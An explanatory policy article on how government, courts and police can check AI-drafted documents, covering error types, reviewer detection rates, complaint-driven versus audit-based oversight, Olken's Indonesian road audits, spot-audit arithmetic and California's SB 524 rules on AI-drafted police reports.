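# How leaders can check AI-drafted work they cannot read in full

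## Why leaders sign texts they have not fully read, and how a check can be measured

Leaders in government, courts and companies routinely approve texts that other people drafted. A minister signs a regulation that a department wrote, a judge signs an order that a law clerk prepared, and a legislator votes on a bill after reading two pages about it. The signer is the leader whose approval gives such a text its force, and a reviewer is anyone who checks the text before the signer approves it. Since about 2023, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have written all or part of a growing share of these drafts. Institutions can check drafts before they are signed in many ways, from random audits to requiring a second approver, and most of these checks are older than AI. We can partly measure whether a check works by counting the errors people catch with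 its help and the hours they spend doing so.

### What AI changes for the signer

Signing without reading every line is ordinary division of labour. Senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates, and they manage the risk through instructions and oversight (Ascher, 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*). In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that interns of about 20 write a good deal of American legislation, although senior staff and then legislators vet it. Congress has fewer people to do that vetting than it once did. Noveck (2025) testified to the House that committee staff were roughly 40% below their 1980 size, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research, audit and budget offices was 45% below its mid-1970s level.

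AI drafting has spread quickly into this arrangement, with little supervision. The US House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. House guidance forbids staff to finalise legislation with AI, but most staff who spoke to the newspaper did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. In June 2026 one member's office filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". In surveys of US state legislative staff, the share who said they use AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, and the newsletter State of the Art quotes one of the surveyors, who thinks the true figure is higher. Irish departments forbid civil servants to use AI to generate answers to parliamentary questions, as Hosford (2026)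 reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. The UK Ministry of Defence leaves checking to individual staff and keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

The most obvious effect is on volume. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into bill text, prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, while members introduced 10,564. The office has 78 attorneys, whose average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–20. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) takes these figures from the office's own testimony. Requests to the office in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *AI is reportedly slopping up the bills in Congress*. None of these numbers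 separates AI drafts from the rest, and some of the load surely has other causes. The evidence on AI itself comes from interviews by Politico, in which a person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. That is one anonymous estimate, and nobody has timed the work. If it is even roughly right, reviewing AI drafts takes more hours than members' staff save by using AI.

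AI also makes it harder for signers to infer from a clear, well-organised memo that somebody spent hours with the material. Loosemore (2026) writes in *The end to governing in prose* that the British state has long made a similar inference, often wrongly, by treating the effort citizens put into writing claims and appeals as a rough proxy for sincerity. With a language model, as Ascher puts it, plausible prose and accurate content are only loosely correlated. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports the effect on expert readers. Models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes, and at first glance their judgments looked formally correct even to the exam jury. On closer reading, the judgments cited statutes that do not exist and applied real provisions where they were irrelevant. The error rate of those 2025 models is out of date,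 but the jury's first impression is still relevant because newer models write at least as well.

A signer who doubts a sentence written by a person can ask the writer where it came from, and a speechwriter who keeps getting things wrong can lose the job. A chatbot will also answer, but Ascher notes that the same model may give different answers at different times and tends to yield to a user who pushes back, so its reply is poor evidence of how the sentence got there. The signer can still ask the aide who passed the draft along, but that aide may know less than before. Politico's sources, as retold in Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, complained that staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply."

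### Where the errors are

A draft can go wrong in at least five ways, and a reviewer has to look in a different place for each.

Invented sources are the best-known kind of error. They are a form of hallucination, which is content that an AI model makes up and states as fact. AI-drafted bills in Congress have cited sections of the US Code that do not exist, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Two US federal judges have had to withdraw AI-drafted orders over errors that nobody caught before the judges signed them. A fabricated citation looks exactly like a real one on the page, but looking it up takes little time and shows whether the source exists.

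Wrong facts are slower to check. The source exists, but the draft misquotes it, misstates a court's holding or gives the wrong figure. A few of these errors show up as contradictions inside the text, such as a column that does not add up. For the rest, the reviewer must open the source and find the passage. An attentive reader can spot an overstated conclusion, such as a claim about the country based on a study of one city, if the draft describes the study. If the draft gives only the conclusion, the reader has to go to the study itself.

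Omissions are even harder to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that a reviewer can check an error of commission, such as a misquoted source, against the record. But nothing in the text points to a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out, so the only way to find the gap is to redo the research. Ascher similarly argues that an agency lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one case but would struggle to confirm that it fits all the relevant ones. He advises against using AI for tasks where verification would take as much work as the task itself. The claim that a reviewer must redo the research is a little too strong, since an expert often knows what a given kind of text should contain. Engadget reports that some AI-drafted bills define "state" as the 50 states, which excludes the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes.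 A lawyer who has drafted many such clauses would probably notice this omission, even though a lay reader would miss it.

The last kind of error is a policy choice that the signer never made and would not want. Wade Ballou, who led the House drafting office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico the example of money that could take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. All four are legally sound, but a deduction is worth more to someone in a high tax bracket, and a grant can reach people who owe no tax, so the drafter who picks one also decides who benefits. Congressional staff had trouble with such distinctions long before chatbots, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026). The choice is visible in the text, but checking the text against sources will not show that it is wrong. Only someone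 who knows what the signer wants can recognise the error, and often that is the signer.

### Counting what a check catches

The detection rate is the share of the errors in a text that a reviewer or a check finds. If a report contains 20 errors and a reviewer finds eight, the rate is 40%. In daily work nobody knows the total, so researchers either add mistakes on purpose, called planted errors, or have experts go through the whole text afterwards. *From Process to Evidence* treats the rate at which people catch incorrect output as the most critical number, but argues that the usual statistics do not apply to it. Lawyers who search a fixed archive can say what share of the relevant documents they found, but each generated brief is a single piece of writing, so a verdict on one does not carry over to the next. That is a good reason not to certify any one draft based on an average. It is a weaker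 objection to comparing two checks on the same drafts with the same planted errors, as most experiments do.

Adding a second reviewer seems the natural remedy for a rate of 40%. Suppose a text has 100 errors and each of two reviewers finds 40. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first one overlooked is no harder for the second than any other, the second finds 40% of the remaining 60, which is 24, and together they find 64. In general, *n* independent reviewers with detection rate *d* find a share of

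1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

of the errors, so a third reviewer would raise the total to 78%. If both reviewers overlook the same errors, however, the pair finds 40% and the second salary buys nothing.

Real reviewers fall between these cases, and where they fall depends a lot on the kinds of error. Suppose half of the errors are visible on the page, half can be found only by checking the sources, and both reviewers read only the page. Each finds 80% of the visible half and none of the other, which is again 40% overall. Together they find 96% of the visible half, or 48% of the total, and adding more reviewers who read only the page can't raise that above 50%. If one of the two instead spends the same hours checking the sources and finds 80% of the hidden half, each reviewer still finds 40% of all errors, but together they find 80%.

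A reviewer or tool can also raise a false alarm by flagging a correct passage as wrong. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. If a tool checks a draft with 1,000 factual statements and flags 90% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the correct ones, the share of its flags that are false alarms depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are wrong to begin with.

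| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |

In the first row, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag works for nine hours to confirm nine errors. Checking every statement would take 83 hours, but the shorter check is only worthwhile if the reviewer takes the hundredth flag as seriously as the first, and many people will not after a long run of false alarms.

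The base rate of defects in AI drafts varies enormously depending on what counts as a defect. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral summaries of bills, tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, though some of those models are now old. When nearly every document has some defect, a flag on the whole document is almost always right but doesn't show the reviewer where to look.

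The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how far AI drafting has spread. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on motions from before the chatbot era and on AI-written versions of them, then run on recent motions. In Sweden the share with at least one AI-assisted paragraph rose from 1.7% in 2022–23 to 9.4% in 2025–26, and the politicians never disclosed it, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. At Westminster the share rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in 2026, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026). ChatGPT became public only at the end of November 2022, so most of that first 3.5% is probably false alarms. The researchers found only one false positive among motions from 2021,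 but they were judging whole texts, a stricter test than a single paragraph. If the detector has continued to flag about 3.5% of purely human motions, false alarms made up nearly all of its flags in 2022 but only about a fifth in 2026, because there was more AI text for the same detector to find.

### What reviewers do with a machine's output

These calculations assume that reviewers work the same way whatever a machine shows them, but reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms, in which people either follow a wrong instruction from the system or fail to act because the system raised no alert. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific writing, applies both to AI-written text, where a reviewer may accept a false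 statement or fail to notice a problem that the AI missed. In a case that predates AI drafting, the British Post Office had 736 of its branch managers wrongly prosecuted on evidence from a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias because officials found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault.

If two reviewers rely on the same AI tool to show them where to look, both will tend to overlook whatever it leaves unmarked. Their misses are then no longer independent, which makes the two-reviewer calculation less reliable.

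The problem gets worse over time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more and more on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and that when such a system later went wrong, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. He studied AI assistance with decisions, and whether the effect is as large for someone reviewing a forty-page draft is an open question. But the finding does mean that a detection rate from the first week of a new procedure may overstate how well the procedure works. A check should therefore be judged by the share of errors it finds, the attention it requires, and whether it keeps working once it has become routine. An hour-long experiment can measure the first two but shows very little about the third, so the record of an institution that has run a check for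 years deserves weight even if it counted errors less precisely.

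## Complaints or random checks: two judges' AI-drafted orders and an audit experiment in Indonesia

The two US federal judges who withdrew AI-drafted rulings in 2025 learned of the errors from the parties to the cases, who had read the rulings closely because they were affected by them. An institution can rely on such readers to find errors and act when they complain, or it can inspect a share of the work whether or not anyone has complained. Political scientists have compared the two methods since the 1980s, and in 2003 and 2004 an economist tried a version of each on 608 village road projects in Indonesia.

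### Two rulings that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of mistakes in his opinion, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, went through when he later asked the judge for an explanation. The opinion quoted two public statements by the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted sentences from earlier court decisions that do not contain them, and said courts had denied some motions to dismiss that they had granted. Neals removed the opinion on 23 July and issued a replacement on 19 August that reached the same result.

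On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Grassley (2025) listed its errors in a parallel letter: the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute and relied on declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record. According to the Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers*, both sides noticed the errors, and two days later the state's lawyers asked the judge to correct the order after consulting the plaintiffs. He replaced it the following day.

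In both chambers, junior staff had used the AI. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket, the court's public file on the case. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern in his New Jersey chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern told nobody and broke both the school's rules and the judge's own ban, which he had until then given his staff only verbally.

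Each judge wrote that his chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, that this one was an early draft, and that it "should have never been docketed". The two replies, both sent through the courts' Administrative Office, are worded so similarly that they may well have drawn on common advice. If their account is right, these cases don't show how well the review works, because the drafts never went through it. Hopkins describes a similar case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI draft and removed them, but the uncorrected file went to the court anyway. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a text, so that a later swap is visible.

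The judges' remedies only partly address their errors. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it, and staff attach a printout of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented precedent, but not the errors reported in his order, which concerned parties, a statute and declarations. The second clerk could catch those by checking the draft against the case file, but probably not by rereading the draft alone. Neals put his ban in writing and added to his review procedure. A written ban is harder to overlook than a spoken one, but it doesn't help the judge notice when somebody breaks it. Other judges and law professors told Bloomberg Government that courts would gain more from embracing the technology (*Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025).

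The complaints got the text corrected quickly, but the cause took three months to come out, because a litigant who sees that a declaration does not exist still can't tell how it got into the order. On 1 August Wingate called the errors "clerical" and declined to explain further. He disclosed the use of AI only in October, after Grassley's letter. Congressional oversight does not always achieve this much. Ban and Hill, in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found that improper government payments to contractors and clients fell after congressional hearings on them, but only slightly compared with the size of the problem.

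### Why a busy overseer waits for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two methods. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a share of the work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it acts when affected outsiders complain. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about Congress, which has a hard time observing or judging what federal agencies do. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains the argument that administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when an agency departs from what Congress wants. Congress may therefore control its agencies even if it seldom inspects them, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better before anyone complains.

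Relying on complaints is attractive because other people do the checking. To find the errors in Wingate's order without help, a supervisor would have had to compare every name and quotation with the case file, and do the same for all the orders that had no errors. The judge had delegated that work to a clerk. The lawyers in the case already knew who their clients were, so they could spot someone wrongly listed as a plaintiff without extra work.

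This kind of alarm depends on someone who is harmed by the error, can see it, has a reason to speak up and is credible to the overseer. The CorMedix defendants met all four conditions. They had lost the motion, had the opinion in front of them, knew what they had and had not said in public, and had lawyers to write the letter. An opponent with enough at stake will even pay for evidence that nobody inside the institution thought to collect. In Arbuckle v Tanner, another case Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never seen them. The opposing lawyers ordered an independent transcript, compared the two and found 39 discrepancies.

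### When the overseer should believe the alarm

The person complaining usually knows more than the overseer and wants something. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modeled what an overseer can learn from such a person. In their model, an agency proposes a new policy, and a legislator must accept it or keep the old one without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informed outsider, the "fire alarm", says that the proposal is better or worse than the existing policy, but may be lying. With probability *v*, a third party then reveals the truth, and an outsider caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. The legislator can also investigate, at some expense, before deciding.

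A lie therefore costs the outsider *t* × *v* on average, so nobody benefits from lying to gain less than that. Suppose a lawyer would lose $20,000 over a false complaint and has an even chance of being caught. The expected cost is $10,000, so a judge can rule out that the lawyer is lying to gain $5,000, but not that the lawyer is lying to gain $1 million. The legislator also learns more if the outsider is known to want the same things, if the truth is likely to come out anyway, or if somebody has visibly spent money or effort on the matter. If none of these conditions holds, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm. If inspection is also too expensive, delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The two also analyse this possibility in *Learning from Oversight* (1994).

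By this reasoning, Neals had cause to doubt the lawyers for CorMedix, since they wanted to get rid of the ruling. But he could open the cited sources and check whether the quotations were there. Wingate had even better grounds to believe the complaint he received, because the plaintiffs, who had won the order, did not oppose the motion to correct it. Cameron and Gordon apply the same logic to elections and conclude that a rival's accusations inform voters only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Even a sincere complaint can be mistaken. Grassley complained that Neals's replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, and Neals answered by quoting the footnote that did. A footnote in Grassley's letter also wrongly names Wingate, instead of Neals, as the judge in the CorMedix case.

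In the model, a legislator who sees an agency spend resources on a proposal can infer that the proposed change is large enough to justify them. A reader can draw a similar inference from a motion that cost a client thousands of dollars in legal fees. AI is likely to weaken that signal in complaints, as it does in memos, so an office that receives a thousand complaints has to rely on the ones it can verify quickly.

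An institution that relies on complaints may also start to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon describe a model of appeal courts in which a dissenting judge alerts the Supreme Court to a bad decision. If that judge's views are extreme, the judge dissents too often, over deviations too small to be worth reversing, and the Supreme Court learns to ignore the dissents.

### Drafts that nobody outside will complain about

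Many drafts that leaders approve have no reader like the CorMedix defendants. If an AI-drafted memo to a minister misreports a study, the people hurt by the resulting decision will never see the memo. The minister's officials can see it, but the mistake doesn't harm them, and pointing it out may annoy the colleague who wrote it. The same goes for talking points, internal risk assessments and summaries of consultation responses. Even fewer people are able to complain about errors in classified papers.

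An error can also go unreported when the text reaches the affected person, because it is in that person's favour. Cameron and Gordon explain a model by the economist Canice Prendergast with the example of students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but not about unexpectedly high ones. An agency that sent out AI-drafted benefit decisions would likewise hear from people it had wrongly refused and from hardly anyone it had wrongly paid. If it judged the drafting tool by these complaints, it would conclude that the tool was too strict. Loosening the tool could then reduce complaints while increasing the number of wrong decisions.

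Complaints also tend to arrive after a document is signed. The flawed CorMedix opinion stood for more than three weeks. That did limited harm because the judge could withdraw it, but a government can't withdraw a payment or a military order so easily. Publishing a draft for comment, as US agencies do with most new regulations, lets people object before it is signed, but this doesn't work for a memo that has to stay private.

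### Olken's audits of village roads

When nobody is likely to complain about errors in a text, an institution can try to recruit people who will, or pay for inspections. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared these options in villages on Java. Each village had money from a national programme, typically about $8,800, to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A team of villagers bought the materials, hired the labour and accounted for the spending at three public meetings. A dishonest team could bill for more rock than it had bought, or for wages it had never paid.

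Olken randomly assigned villages to treatments. In 283 of them, officials learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would certainly inspect the project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. A separate random draw selected about two-thirds of all the villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations to the accountability meetings. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Half of the villages that received invitations also received anonymous comment forms, which people dropped into sealed boxes and a fieldworker summarised at the meeting.

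To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes at random spots in each finished road and recorded the depth of every layer. Olken combined their measurements with local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost, and compared this with the village's accounts. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals, so he built four short test roads to see how much material normally disappears. The auditors had no part in these measurements, so Olken could measure how much theft remained as well as how much the auditors reported.

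| Treatment | Missing funds without it | Missing funds with it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 points |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 points |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 points |

Some villages were assigned both an audit and invitations, so the comparison groups differ and the estimates account for the overlap. The audits reduced missing funds by about 30%. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, though the estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 depending on the statistical method and whether extras such as culverts are counted. The effects of the invitations and the forms are too small to distinguish from zero.

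The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people a meeting, or 40%, and villagers completed about 140 comment forms for each meeting that used them. But the newcomers mostly defended their own interests. In villages with invitations, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. A labourer at the meeting can demand his own pay, but missing gravel makes the road a little worse for everybody, and each villager can hope that somebody else will complain. Materials made up about two-thirds of the road's cost, so the total amount missing hardly changed.

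The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. When schoolchildren took them home, missing funds fell by 5 to 9 points. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing funds did not fall, and the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. Olken concludes that the heads had steered the forms towards supporters of the project. An office that collects complaints about its own AI drafts could similarly steer its requests for comment towards people who support it.

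The audits worked mainly as a threat. Auditors visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction and the others only after the engineers had measured the roads, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most problems were breaches of procedure, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and few could support a prosecution. That may be why about 19% of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. Officials in audited villages also seem to have found another way to profit, because the auditors did not check who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in those villages. Olken calls this evidence of nepotism suggestive, because officials might also have hired relatives they trusted to work well.

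A later reanalysis suggests a smaller difference between audits and monitoring by villagers. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. Monitoring by villagers reduced missing funds by 8 to 10 percentage points where no audit was expected, about as much as the audits did, but had almost no effect where one was. The pattern is clearest in villages where schools distributed the invitations. Without an audit, missing funds there averaged 21.2%, against 30.3% in villages with neither treatment. With an audit, they averaged 20.1%, against 19.2% for audits alone. Villagers who knew that auditors were coming attended less, spoke less and raised fewer problems, perhaps because they thought their own contribution would make no difference. The groups are small once the sample is split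 this way, and Olken did not design the experiment for this comparison. Still, the results suggest that an institution that adds audits to a working complaints system may get less than the sum of their separate effects.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI drafts. Olken measured theft, which is deliberate, but an aide who passes on an invented quotation usually doesn't know it is there, so the threat of an audit would have to work by persuading the aide to check the draft. That is plausible, but the 30% reduction in theft doesn't show how large the effect would be. Olken's audits were also certain, whereas a spot audit covers only part of the work. He thought that a probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but he did not test it, and villages that faced the usual 4% chance still lost more than a quarter of the money. The costs were encouraging,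 since each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

The reasons villagers' monitoring had so little effect carry over better, because who gains from complaining and who controls the channel for complaints matter whether the fault is a theft or a mistake. Like the missing gravel, an error in a regulation that costs each of a million people two dollars gives no one much reason to complain, so an institution should not expect to hear about it.

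### How much a spot audit finds

A spot audit is a full check of a randomly chosen part of the work. Suppose a report makes 300 factual claims, of which six are wrong, and an auditor picks 30 at random and compares each with its source. The first wrong claim has a 270 in 300 chance of escaping the sample. If it escapes, the second has a 269 in 299 chance, and so on. The chance that all six escape is

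(270 × 269 × 268 × 267 × 266 × 265) / (300 × 299 × 298 × 297 × 296 × 295) ≈ 0.53

so the auditor hits at least one error about 47% of the time. Larger samples improve the odds, with diminishing returns:

| Claims checked | Chance of hitting at least one of the 6 errors | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 74% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 91% | 2.0 |
| 150 | 99% | 3.0 |

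The auditor would have to check 117 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim. All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong claim they check. An auditor who recognises 80% of them would have only about a 40% chance of finding one in 30 checks.

The audit is a weak way to clean up a text. It catches only errors in the claims the auditor checks, so checking 30 claims out of 300 removes a tenth of the errors on average and leaves the rest for the signer. A clean sample is not very reassuring either, because a report with 27 wrong claims out of 300 would pass a 30-claim audit about one time in twenty.

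Spot audits are more useful for deciding which drafts need a full check. Suppose an institution has ten reports of 300 claims each, with 60 errors among them, and fully checks any report in which a sample of 30 claims contains an error. If every report has six errors, the institution checks 52% of all claims and finds 47% of the errors, slightly worse than if it had checked half of everything. If instead two reports have 30 errors each and the other eight have none, each bad report has a 96% chance of failing its audit, and the institution finds about 96% of the errors by checking 27% of the claims. Quality may well vary this much in an office where some people verify what a chatbot gives them and others pass it on unchecked.

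An auditor who knows where errors tend to occur can do better than a purely random draw. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims are quotations, citations and figures, and these contain four of the six errors. An auditor who spends 24 of the 30 checks on that group and six on the remaining 240 claims has an 89% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 47% for a random draw. If the risky group contains only one error, roughly its proportional share, the chance is still 47%, the same as for a random draw. If all six errors are among the other claims, the chance drops to 14%, so an auditor should adjust the split as results come in.

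Sampling a text's claims will not reveal omissions. To find those, the auditor has to redo some of the research, perhaps on one question chosen at random. An audit can also miss errors if it samples the wrong documents. Neals and Wingate could have audited every draft that came to them for approval and still missed an early version that went straight to the docket, but an audit of published orders might have caught it.

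The threat of an audit can also change how people draft, as it changed behavior in Indonesia, if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose an aide saves two hours by not checking an AI draft with six errors, the office audits one draft in ten, and the auditor checks 30 of the draft's 300 claims. An audit would have a 47% chance of finding at least one error, so the aide's overall chance of being caught is a little under 5%. The penalty would have to be as bad for the aide as more than 40 hours of extra work before checking became the better choice. A smaller penalty would be enough if the aide takes some pride in the result. The office can strengthen the deterrent by auditing more drafts, taking larger samples or making failures more embarrassing. Olken found the largest effect among village heads who faced re-election within two years, which fits this reasoning.

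The threat of an audit does not affect the language model's output, so it only works on a person who has the time and access to check the sources. If auditors only look up citations, aides will learn to check the citations and neglect the figures, much as the Javanese officials may have switched from padding bills to hiring relatives. Checking a few claims of every kind gives aides less reason to do this.

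## Marking AI-written text: police reports in California and court filings in Florida

An auditor who wants to focus on the AI-written parts of a text needs to know which parts those are. Provenance marking, meaning labels or records of AI's role in a text, can take three forms. A label on the whole document shows only that AI had some part in it. Passage-level marking identifies the sentences AI wrote. An institution can also keep the AI's original draft so that anyone with access can compare it with the final text.

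Marking AI-written text saves a reviewer less work when AI wrote most of the document. Suppose a document makes 100 factual statements and ten are wrong. If AI wrote 20 of the statements, including eight of the wrong ones, a reviewer who checks only the marked passages finds 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work. If AI wrote 90 statements, including nine of the wrong ones, checking only the marked passages is no better than checking 90 statements at random. AI-drafted police reports can be close to the second case. In Warren, Michigan, officers who tried out an AI drafting tool had to write as little as 10% of their narratives themselves, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026).

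### The checks built into Draft One

The tool in Warren was Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Hundreds of US police departments use it. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words. It does not process the video, so anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud is missing unless the officer adds it. The officer then edits and signs the draft. Prosecutors rely on these reports to choose charges and negotiate pleas. Fradella and White point out that nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve the case.

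Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several features meant to make officers read what they sign. Where the audio lacks a detail the report needs, the model leaves a bracketed blank, and the software rejects any report that still contains one. This deals with omissions the model can recognise, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that an officer in a hurry can delete the blank.

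A department can also have the software plant errors in the draft, which the officer must remove before submitting it. Axon's example is an international spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. Removing these errors shows that the officer looked over the text. They can't be used to estimate a detection rate, as the planted errors in experiments can, because they are so absurd that anyone who skims the page will see them.

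A real error can be much harder to notice. Fradella and White recount a test of Draft One on a past case, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman said on the recording that there were no threats. The officer who reviewed the draft caught the mistake, but someone looking only for squirrels would have had no reason to stop at that sentence.

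Departments can also require or recommend that officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before submitting a report. Deleting or moving words counts towards the total, so an officer with a 400-word draft can meet the 10% threshold by moving a 40-word passage to another paragraph. Where the minimum is mandatory, an officer whose draft is already accurate still has to change it.

At the end, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe that it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can reword this statement. They can also let officers use Draft One without letting them watch the footage, and Axon blocks newly created roles from watching it until an administrator grants permission. Officers without that permission could compare the draft with the transcript and their own memory,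 but not with the recording. If the transcription software got a word wrong, checking the draft against the transcript would not reveal the error.

Axon also has a more cautious default. Unless their department changes it, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or for incidents that ended in an arrest. This keeps the tool away from the most serious cases without relying on how carefully anyone reads the drafts. An officer could get around the restriction by describing the incident differently, but the audit log records both attempts.

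### Who wrote which sentence

In 2025 EFF obtained police reports, emails, software settings and contracts from departments that used Draft One, and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a finished report the AI had written. The software saved neither its first draft nor any later version, so the draft was gone once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell whether officers were correcting the drafts or just approving them.

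EFF asked Axon for clarification and had received no reply when it published, but Axon had already explained its reasoning to police customers at a roundtable about the product. An Axon manager said there that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every version of a report. EFF objects that a Draft One report, unlike one an officer types, has two authors. That is a good objection, because the reason to keep the draft is to show which of them wrote what. Without it, EFF warns, an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and the excuse would be hard to disprove.

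The investigation also showed that even the simplest label can make reports easier to find. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for their AI-assisted reports, the department replied that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, so it could search for the words "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 from about four months. An auditor needs such a list to check a random sample of AI-drafted reports. By May 2026, Axon's guide described a usage report that covers every user in a department, which gives administrators another way to compile the list.

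### What California now requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025 (KVPR, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a label, a saved draft, a log and a signature. According to the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written fully or partly by AI must identify the program and state prominently that AI was used. This notice can appear on each page or within the body of the report. An earlier version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), would have required it on every page.

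The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the draft. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so an officer does not have to answer for a sentence they deleted.

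The law applies to AI systems that draft a narrative from camera recordings or from a report the officer has dictated. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* stresses that the law does not cover every use of AI or every public agency. It may well not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a polished report.

Supporters of the bill argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on the police report and do no investigation of their own, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. If so, prosecutors need to know how the report was produced. The state's police chiefs and its Peace Officers Research Association opposed the bill. In response to concerns about the burden, the bill's author said that existing products already included the footer and the audit trail. However, Axon's Draft One, at least, did not save the draft. When Newsom signed the law, EFF concluded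 that police would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

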